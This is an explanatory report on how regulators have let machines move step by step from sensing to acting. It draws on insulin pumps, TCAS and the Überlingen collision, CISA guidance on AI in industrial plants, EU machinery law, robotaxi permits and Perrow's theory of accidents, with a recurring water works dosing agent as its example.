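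Reviewers can also practise. Manzey and colleagues note that in earlier studies with the simulated capsule, students relied less on the aid if they had seen it fail during training. The water works could similarly plant ten wrong doses among a month's recommendations and block them from reaching the pump. If the operators stopped only six, 60% would be a better estimate for the works' calculation than 80%.

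## How did medicine, aviation and industrial plants let machines go from sensing to acting?

Regulators in medicine and aviation have let machines act in stages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let an insulin pump stop by itself before it let software choose doses. In aviation, a warning system began to recommend manoeuvres for pilots to fly by hand, and some autopilots can now fly them. Industrial plants have no comparable series of approvals, but in 2025 nine security agencies published advice on how close to the machinery AI should come.

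### Stopping an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can lower glucose far enough to cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little lets it climb, which usually does damage more slowly. An insulin pump supplies a small background flow all day and larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or correct high glucose. A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading every few minutes from a sensor under the skin.

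At first the glucose monitor only displayed its readings and sounded alarms, and the wearer decided what the insulin pump should do. The first US system that acted on the readings, the MiniMed 530G with Enlite, could only stop the pump. Medtronic (2013) announced the system's FDA approval on September 27, 2013. When the wearer's glucose falls to a preset level, an alarm sounds, and if the wearer doesn't respond, the pump stops. The level can be anywhere from 60 to 90 milligrams per decilitre, according to Healio's *FDA approves first artificial pancreas system with threshold suspension* (2013), and the pump can stay off for two hours.

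This is level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine gives a person limited time to veto an action and then acts. Level 5, which requires approval, would have been useless to the people who most needed help, because someone who is asleep or unconscious can't approve anything.

A rough calculation shows why stopping insulin is a safer power to grant than dosing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump supplies one unit of insulin an hour, each unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the true level is 120. If the sensor reads 80 too low, the pump stops for two hours and withholds two units, so glucose rises to about 220, which is unhealthy but rarely an emergency. Now suppose the sensor reads 80 too high and the software is allowed to give insulin. The reading is 200, so the software gives 1.6 units to bring the level down to 120. The true level falls to 40 instead, which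 is low enough to cause confusion or a seizure.

If the sensor reads too high, a system that can only stop the pump leaves it running, as an ordinary pump would. The wearer is no worse off unless they rely on the automatic stop and no longer check for themselves.

The system's name may have encouraged that kind of reliance. The FDA created a product category for it called "Artificial Pancreas Device System, Threshold Suspend", although a real pancreas also releases insulin. AJMC's *Amid uproar over term artificial pancreas, how will patients, payers respond* quotes a Medtronic spokeswoman who said the company did not want people to think the system was fully automated. She called the system the first in the US to act on sensor readings "in a particular situation".

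Medtronic had sold the same system outside the US since 2009, according to JDRF (2013), a charity that funds diabetes research. The four-year gap may reflect the FDA's caution or when Medtronic applied, so approval dates are an imperfect measure of how long a regulator withheld a power.

### Three devices in place of one

The next step was to let software give insulin. At first the FDA approved such software only as part of one predefined combination of sensor, pump and program, according to Drug Discovery News' *A new diabetes management option*. It put the whole system in class III, its category for high-risk devices.

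The FDA then began to authorise the parts separately, in a sequence reported by MedTech Dive. In March 2018, it authorised Dexcom's G6 sensor as the first "integrated" glucose monitor, meaning it can feed its readings to other companies' devices. In February 2019, it authorised a Tandem pump as the first "alternate controller enabled" pump, which can take commands from separate software. In December 2019, it authorised that software, Tandem's Control-IQ, as the first "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The American College of Physicians' *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable, automated insulin dosing controller* (2020) describes the three together as a complete automated dosing system.

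The sensor, pump and controller all went through the FDA's De Novo process, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The agency sets requirements for each new type, known as special controls. A company with a later device of that type can then use the 510(k) route by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company that makes only sensors can therefore sell them without also building a pump and a controller.

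The FDA authorised sensing first, then acting, then planning. It allowed Tandem's insulin pump to take commands from a separate controller ten months before it allowed any interoperable controller to send them. This order is safe because a pump without a controller does only what its wearer tells it to do. The owner of a software agent could likewise build and test a narrow tool for sending payments and decide later whether the agent may use it.

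Dosing software went from a class III system to a process for low- and moderate-risk devices, although insulin was no less dangerous. Separate authorisation makes the connections between devices more important, because the company that designs the controller needs to know how wrong or how late another company's sensor readings might be. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA had assessed Control-IQ for reliability but still warned that insulin delivery could be delayed.

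Citeline's *Tandem Wins FDA Clearance On First Stand-Alone Glycemic Controller* reports that Control-IQ was the first system of its kind to both adjust the background flow of insulin and give correction boluses automatically. Engineers call it a "hybrid" closed loop because the wearer still announces meals. This is mainly because the sensor can't detect a meal until glucose has started to rise, and insulin given under the skin then takes longer to work than the food does. To dose in time without an announcement, the software would have to predict the meal, and if the wearer then skipped it, the insulin could push their glucose too low.

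Tandem aimed to increase "time in range", the share of the day that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (Caffrey, 2019, *Tandem Gets FDA Clearance for Insulin Pump System*). Like the average loss at the water works, this measure can hide the worst cases, because a person who is out of range for six hours a day may be slightly high or dangerously low.

### Advice that pilots must follow

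Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup in the cockpit that works from radio signals exchanged with nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew about another aircraft and helps them look for it. The simplest version, TCAS I, issues only traffic advisories. TCAS II can also issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that they advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

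In TCAS II, the traffic advisory covers sensing and analysis, and the resolution advisory adds planning. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre. This looks like level 4 on the ten-level scale, at which a computer recommends one option, but the pilot isn't supposed to weigh the recommendation against others. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU), quoted by FlightGlobal, describes TCAS II as a "semi-automatic system" and a last line of defence. The only procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions.

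### The Überlingen collision

The rules were less clear on the night of July 1, 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft approached each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Only one controller was working while his colleague rested, an arrangement that the management had tolerated for years. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

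| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts to instruct the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Resolution advisory: descend | Resolution advisory: climb. At the same moment, the pilot starts to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the advisory to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
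| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed that their instructions conflicted. At 21:35:02 the pilot pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and two seconds after that the pilot pushed the controls forward again. The crew had half a minute to choose between the controller, who sounded certain, and the machine's conflicting instruction.

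Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, even with its crew's hesitation, although the controller had acted too late to guarantee the required separation. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended.

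Neither the controller nor TCAS had the information needed to prevent this. TCAS takes no account of a controller's spoken instructions. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent to the controller in Zurich until 23 seconds after their resolution advisory, 13 seconds before the collision.

The controller spoke only seven seconds after the first traffic advisory. If he had noticed nothing, TCAS would have been the only protection left, so it would be wrong to conclude that the aircraft would have been safer without it. But when an organisation adds a second authority over the same action, it also has to decide which one prevails.

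Aviation's rulemakers had not clearly settled whether TCAS took priority over the controller. The BFU lists the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advisory as an immediate cause of the collision. It also found that the rules on TCAS, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) down to the manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) argues in *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that blaming the Tupolev's crew was unfair, since US rules put TCAS above the controller but ICAO's rules at the time did not address the question.

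Albright describes a near miss over Japan 17 months earlier, in which a trainee controller's instruction also conflicted with TCAS. Two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet, by his account, and eleven people were seriously injured.

The same problem could arise at the water works. Suppose an agent raises the chlorine dose because a probe reads low, while an operator lowers it because a laboratory sample reads high. Either change might be sensible alone, but if they take effect on different pumps, the water could get a dose that nobody chose. The manager would need a rule about whose setting prevails and a way to tell the other party immediately that it has been overruled.

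### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

If pilots must follow a resolution advisory anyway, there is less reason to make them fly it by hand. Airbus has since given some of its airliners an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre, though the pilot can still switch it off.

Automating the response would have saved little time in the Boeing, whose pilot responded in about two seconds. The aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute 12 seconds later. Automation might have helped more in the Tupolev, where an autopilot could have started to climb while the crew were still discussing what to do. But the crew had begun to descend when the advisory came, and a pilot who trusted the controller could have overridden the autopilot. Automating the action helps when pilots are slow, but the crew still need to know which authority to obey when two disagree.

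Letting an autopilot follow TCAS advisories also carries a risk, because it would carry out a wrong advisory, whereas a pilot who sees the other aircraft clearly may be able to avoid the mistake. This protection is doubtful, since the pilot has only seconds to judge, and the rule against questioning advisories exists because pilots can judge wrongly.

### AI in industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is a guide to using AI in the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary unless some other rule requires a plant's owner to follow it.

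The agencies arrange uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way to map an industrial network from the machinery up to the company's offices. The last column below applies it to the water works:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use | At the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supply data for training models | The chlorine probe and pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models detect faults, balance loads or hold a safe state | The device that sets the pump's rate |
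| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The operators' dosing screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions | The store of past readings |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents analyse exported data and improve workflows | Purchasing and planning |

Models that make numerical predictions typically belong at levels 0 to 3, while language models belong at levels 4 and 5, in the offices. This keeps the most general systems furthest from the machinery. A small model at level 1 may help to control equipment while a much more capable language model at level 4 or 5 may only analyse data, so the arrangement doesn't follow a simple order from sensing to acting. The small model has a narrow job that engineers can test, and it can respond quickly.

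The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant, partly because they can invent plausible but false answers. Another reason is that an AI system may be too slow for a process with strict timing requirements.

### Sending data out

An agent with a permanent connection into the plant's network could give attackers a way in. CISA and its co-authors therefore prefer that the plant push the required data out to the AI system rather than give it persistent access. If data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and an audited holding area.

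A truly one-way connection is a more reliable way to stop an agent from acting than an instruction. The dosing agent would receive copies of the readings but have no route back to the pump, even if an attacker took it over. To let the agent control the pump, the water works would have to build that route, which is harder to do by accident than changing a setting. But the agent also couldn't order a fresh reading, and would have to ask an operator to open the sampling valve.

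Exporting data has risks even if the agent can never act, because flow rates, temperatures and pressures can reveal what a plant is doing. The agencies warn that a model trained on these readings may retain information that would otherwise soon lose its value to an outsider. They also advise against sharing sensitive data with models that someone else hosts.

In their worked example, which stays at the advisory stage, a fictional company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed is that the company may replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, particularly if maintenance staff trusted the predictions and cut back their ordinary inspections, which could happen even though the system doesn't control the generator.

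### Limits on control, and a way back

For AI that controls equipment, CISA and its co-authors advise owners to limit active control without a person in the loop, warning that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They suggest creating points where a person can intervene, using methods such as safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors.

The water works could extend its two-probe rule for raising the chlorine dose at night by having the pump's controller ignore the agent, hold the last safe dose and call an operator if the probes differ by more than a fixed amount. This works only if the probes don't share a fault.

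The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for when to do so. This resembles runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller. The water works might return to a fixed dosing schedule if the agent's chlorine estimates failed to match three laboratory results in a row.

The works can withdraw the agent's power in this way only if it has something to replace the agent. If it has removed the old controller to save money, or if its operators no longer remember how to set a dose, demotion could be more dangerous than leaving the agent in charge. CISA and its co-authors recognise that staff can lose manual skills, and recommend training them to check an AI system against other evidence, including their own senses, and to know what to do when its output is wrong. They also advise owners to test AI first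 on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the working plant.

The guide doesn't give a level of reliability at which a system should gain or lose control. The omission is understandable, because the agencies wrote the guide for everything from dams to factories, but it leaves the hardest decisions to each plant.

### Safety functions that learn

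The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers machines such as presses and factory robots. It gives special treatment to safety functions, which reduce a risk and could increase it if they fail. One example is a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes too close. Under the regulation, software can be a safety component, just as a physical guard can.

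Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must always assess the six categories listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of these involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in to perform a safety function. Manufacturers may still sell safety functions that learn, but not on the basis of their own assessment alone. It is less clear how the wording applies to a model that finished learning before it left the factory.

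The European Commission can add a category to this list without waiting for accidents if the category presents a serious risk and the existing methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. When the Commission judges the severity of a possible injury, it must consider how reversible the injury would be. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar test at ExxonMobil.

The regulation will apply from January 20, 2027. A correction moved the date from January 14, according to IBF Solutions. Some industry representatives had asked for a longer delay because many of the technical standards would not be ready until 2026.

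The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, directs the Commission to add more detailed rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Manufacturers will then find the relevant requirements in the machinery law and will not also have to follow the EU's separate AI Act. The new rules must cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Until specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

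In a memorandum, the UK government says it expects these high-risk rules to cover relatively few machines at present. An AI system that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count as a safety function, but one whose failure could endanger people may still qualify as a safety component. The distinction could be hard to draw. For example, software that speeds up a robot arm improves performance but may also give people less time to get out of the way.

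### Which power did each hold back longest?

| Field | Earlier powers | Power held back longest |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | Measure glucose, then stop the pump | Choosing and giving doses, with meals still announced by the wearer |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Warn of traffic, then choose a manoeuvre | Flying the manoeuvre |
| Industrial plants, under the 2025 guidance | Analyse exported data, then recommend actions | Controlling equipment without a person in the loop; language models should not make safety decisions at all |

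CISA and its co-authors only advise, so they can't withhold powers from a machine. The EU can, but its machinery law instead limits the manufacturer, which can't approve a safety function that learns without outside review.

The first two sequences differ mainly because software can stop an insulin pump but not an aircraft in flight. The FDA could therefore allow a limited action, stopping the pump for two hours, before any software chose doses. A system that could only cancel an aircraft's manoeuvre would do little to prevent a collision, so TCAS had to be able to plan before it could do anything useful beyond warning pilots.

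How long a machine should only advise also depends on whether someone is ready to act on its advice. A pilot in the cockpit is awake and trained to carry out an instruction within seconds, so aviation could separate planning from action and leave the flying to people. A person with diabetes has to sleep, and advice about a dose at three in the morning is useless unless it wakes them. A long advisory stage was therefore much less useful for insulin, and once software could choose correction doses overnight, it made sense to let it give them too. A water works with no night shift also has nobody ready to act on advice overnight, while one with operators on duty around the clock can keep its agent advisory for longer.

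## How are self-driving vehicles licensed step by step?

Regulators have let self-driving software drive on public roads early, with a person in the driver's seat, but have held back permission to remove that person. An advisory stage like the one for pilots would be little use, because a car in traffic can't wait for someone to approve each turn of the wheel. Regulators also limit where, when and how fast the software may drive, and can relax each limit separately.

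### Who drives, who watches and who takes over?

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation by the roles that the person and the system play in driving. "Driving" means the second-by-second work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing the destination. The "fallback" is the person or system that takes over, or brings the car to a safe stop, when the driving system fails or meets conditions it can't handle.

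| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person, immediately |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System, within set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

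Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* explains that at Level 2, the driver must supervise throughout and take over all of the driving whenever necessary. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must stay ready to respond. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that a Level 2 feature "does not become Level 3 because the driver looks away".

A Level 2 driving system already senses, analyses, makes small plans and acts. It might not gain any new powers between Levels 2 and 4, but it becomes more autonomous because the person no longer has to watch the road at Level 3 or be ready to take over at Level 4.

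The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, and a manufacturer doesn't have to go through them in order. A company can develop a Level 4 taxi without ever selling a Level 2 or Level 3 car. It may put an employee in the driver's seat during testing, but the system is still Level 4 because the level depends on the role the designers intended for the person. The levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, according to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, so the same car might offer Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and Level 2 everywhere else.

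### The conditions a system may drive in

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as dry city streets below 35 mph, in daylight, inside a marked area. A Level 4 rating means little without this domain, since a shuttle that circles a car park and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be Level 4.

Like the water works' limit on dosing, this limit has to be built into the machine. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. Manufacturers must also explain what a car does if conditions change during a trip, such as when fog arrives. The car usually tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop.

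Stopping is a reasonable default for one car, but less so for a whole fleet. Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reports that more than 60 Waymo robotaxis were stranded in traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

### California's permits

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing, then commercial deployment. The table gives the main requirements for cars. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, compared with 50,000 for cars.

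| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Road testing needed first | Evidence, besides a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | None | Driver records and a training programme |
| Testing without a driver | None | 50,000 miles with a test driver | Collisions, hard braking, system failures; remote support; a plan for emergency crews |
| Deployment without a driver | None | 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit | Collisions, hard braking, immobilised cars; remote support; a data recorder |
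| Deployment at Level 3 | Someone ready to take over | 50,000 miles with a test driver | Collisions, hard braking, system failures; a data recorder; a plan to educate buyers |

A Level 3 car therefore skips the driverless test, which would make no sense for a car that needs a person as its fallback.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires test drivers to have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and to have had no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in ten years. They must also practise recovering from hazardous situations as part of their training. When the car is tested without a driver inside, it must keep a communication link to remote staff. A remote assistant can give the car advice or a new task, while a remote driver can steer and brake it. A "driverless" car therefore has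 nobody in the driver's seat, but people elsewhere may still be helping it.

A fleet of 50 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so 50,000 miles can reveal frequent faults but can't establish that a car is less deadly than a human driver.

Much more depends on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to cover hardware and software failures, dangerous behaviour when nothing has failed, the AI itself, cyber security and daily operations. It must also explain how it tests for hazards it hasn't thought of. The DMV can call in outside experts, and can conduct tests before it approves a deployment. But the manufacturer writes the argument and collects most of the data, so a lot depends on how hard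 the reviewers look for omissions.

### A separate permission to charge fares

A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out pilot and deployment programmes, each with one version for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without. A company needs the matching DMV permit to enter any of them. It may carry members of the public in all of them, but may charge fares only in the deployment programmes.

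The division is useful even though charging a fare doesn't make a car more likely to crash. The CPUC asks about matters that a driving test wouldn't cover, and it requires companies that want to run driverless services to submit a plan for protecting passengers. A company that can't charge also has less reason to expand quickly.

In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to expand its service area and add a new vehicle, the Ojai. In May, the CPUC asked how the company handles emergencies such as the San Francisco power cut, and how it stops children from riding alone. Infobae reports that the Ojai began carrying passengers for free in June, while older Waymo cars still charged fares. The CPUC approved the request on August 14. The DMV had approved the same areas in 2025 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

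The CPUC may change these programmes. CPUC (2025) opened a new review in August 2025 that includes driver assistance and privately owned autonomous cars. A commissioner proposed a first ruling, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), in September 2026.

### Widening and narrowing a permit

A car can also be given more freedom in ways other than removing the driver. Under California's deployment rules, a manufacturer must apply again before it adds a new area or type of road, changes the days or hours of operation, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction such as one on bad weather. For each application, it updates its safety case and tests for at least 25,000 miles throughout the intended domain, half the original distance.

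The speed rule applies only to increases of more than 15 mph, so a rise from 25 to 40 mph would not trigger this requirement, even though it multiplies the car's kinetic energy by about two and a half.

A company can wait to start driving in a place where it has permission. Waymo's August approval covered 18 counties and allowed it to more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). The company said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego while it continued to test in Sacramento.

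The DMV can narrow a permit in the same ways, by cutting the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or by requiring a test driver to return. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone can finish investigating. The manufacturer can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force while the manufacturer waits.

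*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 17, 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. By banning cars from one type of road, a regulator can respond to a problem there without shutting down a company's city service. In 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

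A manufacturer that wants a restriction lifted submits data on how it has fixed the problem. California sets no minimum mileage for this, so the DMV has to decide how much evidence is enough while the company is losing business.

### The UK and the United Nations

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. A Level 2 car can't qualify, however well it drives, because a driver must monitor it. The Act separates features that need a "user-in-charge", who must take over when asked, from those that don't. The user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives itself, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys without one. California's permits form a sequence, but the UK Act does not require a company to offer features with a user-in-charge before features without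 one.

The Act also sets a different safety standard, under which ministers must set principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is harder to meet than the average driver's record, which includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In June 2025 the UK government said it aimed to bring the full licensing system into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

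The United Nations writes technical rules that many countries use to approve vehicles. Its regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted by governments in 2020, covers a Level 3 system that stays in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation first limited the system to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. Here too, regulators allowed the system to do more while still requiring a person who could take over.

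When the system asks the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. In that time the car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. At the higher limit, the system must therefore be able to handle much more road without help.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for vehicles that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements. The first is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It covers everything from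 small four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The second is a global technical regulation, which a country such as the United States would have to write into its own law.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what manufacturers must provide under the proposal for the second version, including a safety case, a company safety management system, monitoring after the vehicles go on sale, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the forum chose not to set a single pass mark in the draft. A single mark would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could meet it on easy roads. With a safety case, however, approval authorities in two countries could reach different conclusions from the same argument.

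These rules are for approving vehicles, and a country can still decide which of its roads an approved vehicle may use. The June regulation can't take effect before the end of 2026, because governments have at least six months to object.

### Should drivers supervise first?

Every company that wants to run robotaxis in California must start with test drivers. The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary customers should also spend years supervising a system that may eventually replace them as drivers.

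Tesla has followed that course by selling a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer, brake and follow a route while the owner watches. This approach is attractive because hundreds of thousands of owners encounter more kinds of road and weather than any test fleet could, and they can step in when the software makes a mistake. Each intervention also gives engineers a case to study.

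John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that employees who tried an early motorway system had napped, used their phones or put on make-up at speed. Their behaviour was much what one would expect from the lumberjack experiments. Waymo abandoned that product and concentrated instead on cars that would not need their passengers' help, starting in small areas.

Suppose that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. An update then makes the software five times better, but drivers see so few mistakes that they catch only 90%. (All the figures are illustrative.)

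| | Miles between dangerous mistakes | Share the driver catches | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 |
| After the update | 50,000 | 90% | 500,000 |
| After the update, with no driver | 50,000 | 0% | 50,000 |

The better software doubles the crash rate, but this result depends on how much drivers' attention falls. If drivers still caught 98% of the mistakes, the update would cut crashes by more than half. A camera that checks where the driver is looking may help, but a driver can look in the right place and still miss the problem, as some of the space capsule students did.

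The last row shows a problem with using supervised driving as evidence. Before the update, the car crashes so rarely that it hardly seems to need a driver, yet without one even the improved car would crash 20 times as often. To learn how the software would perform alone, engineers have to work out whether each intervention prevented a crash, and find the mistakes that the driver missed but that happened to do no harm.

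A company that goes straight to running driverless cars in a small area learns little about snow or country roads, and if it has misjudged the software, nobody in the car can correct the software's mistakes. Pedestrians bear some of that risk without having agreed to it. But a small area lets the company test nearly every street beforehand and limits the harm from a mistake to one part of one city.

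Trained test drivers are the better supervisors, because their employer can limit their shifts, watch them and replace them. They can still fail, as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was looking away. But California's rules are strictest for the people most likely to supervise well. The state's regulations define an "autonomous vehicle" as Level 3 or above, so a Level 2 car needs none of these permits, and its owner needs no special training to supervise it. A city that let a private citizen test a Level 4 car without a permit or special training would be breaking the state's rules.

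### Current safety records

Waymo claims its driverless cars have driven more than 220 million miles with an estimated 94% fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers would have had over the same distance, the Los Angeles Times reports. If human drivers would have had a hypothetical 50 such collisions, Waymo's cars would have had three. Two more would lower the improvement to 90%, so a few additional collisions wouldn't overturn the result.

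The estimate is Waymo's own, and it depends on the human drivers chosen for comparison. Because Waymo decides where its cars go, a fair comparison needs people driving on similar streets at similar times. Doing better than drivers in general doesn't show that the cars would do better than the careful and competent drivers in the UK Act, although a 94% reduction is large enough that they may.

Tesla said in November 2025 that North American drivers using its supervised system travelled about five million miles between major collisions, against about 700,000 for the average US driver. This is weaker evidence, because Teslas are newer than the average car and their owners may use the system more on easy roads. Tesla also counts its own crashes from data the cars send back, while the national average relies on different records. Even if the comparison is fair, it measures the software and the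 driver together. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

The two companies' figures don't show which approach is safer, because one company counts serious injuries and the other counts major collisions, on different roads and with different human comparisons. California requires permit holders to report miles, collisions and hard braking, but these reports don't allow a comparison either, because a company that sells only Level 2 systems doesn't need a permit.

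Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its 220 million miles probably came from slower streets. The fleet could have 94% fewer serious collisions overall and still be dangerous on freeways, where the DMV has now stopped it from driving. Judging the ban would require comparing Waymo's collisions per freeway mile with those of human drivers on the same roads.

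## What goes wrong when a machine's sensing, planning and action are tightly coupled?

A driverless car on a freeway can detect an obstacle, misjudge it and swerve faster than a passenger can look up. In a tightly coupled system like this, a sensing error reaches the wheels or the brakes before anyone can check it. Tight coupling contributed to two airliner crashes, two well-known accidents with self-driving cars, and a traffic jam in San Francisco in December 2025.

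### Tight coupling and complex interaction

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that together make a system dangerous. Tight coupling means that processes can't wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack to absorb a failure. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't expect.

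A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If one part fails, others follow, but everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures that its staff could easily handle one at a time may combine into something nobody foresaw. Three Mile Island had four such failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Perrow calls the result a "normal" accident, meaning that the system's design makes it inevitable, even if it is rare.

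Suppose the water works has two chlorine probes fed by the same thin pipe, and the pipe clogs. The water standing in it loses its chlorine, so both probes show a falling level. The agent's rule allows it to raise the dose at night if two probes agree, so it does, although the probes only appeared to be independent. If the treated water then sits in a tank for six hours, a laboratory test may reveal the overdose in time. If the water flows straight to the town, the system is tightly coupled, and people drink it before a test can detect the error.

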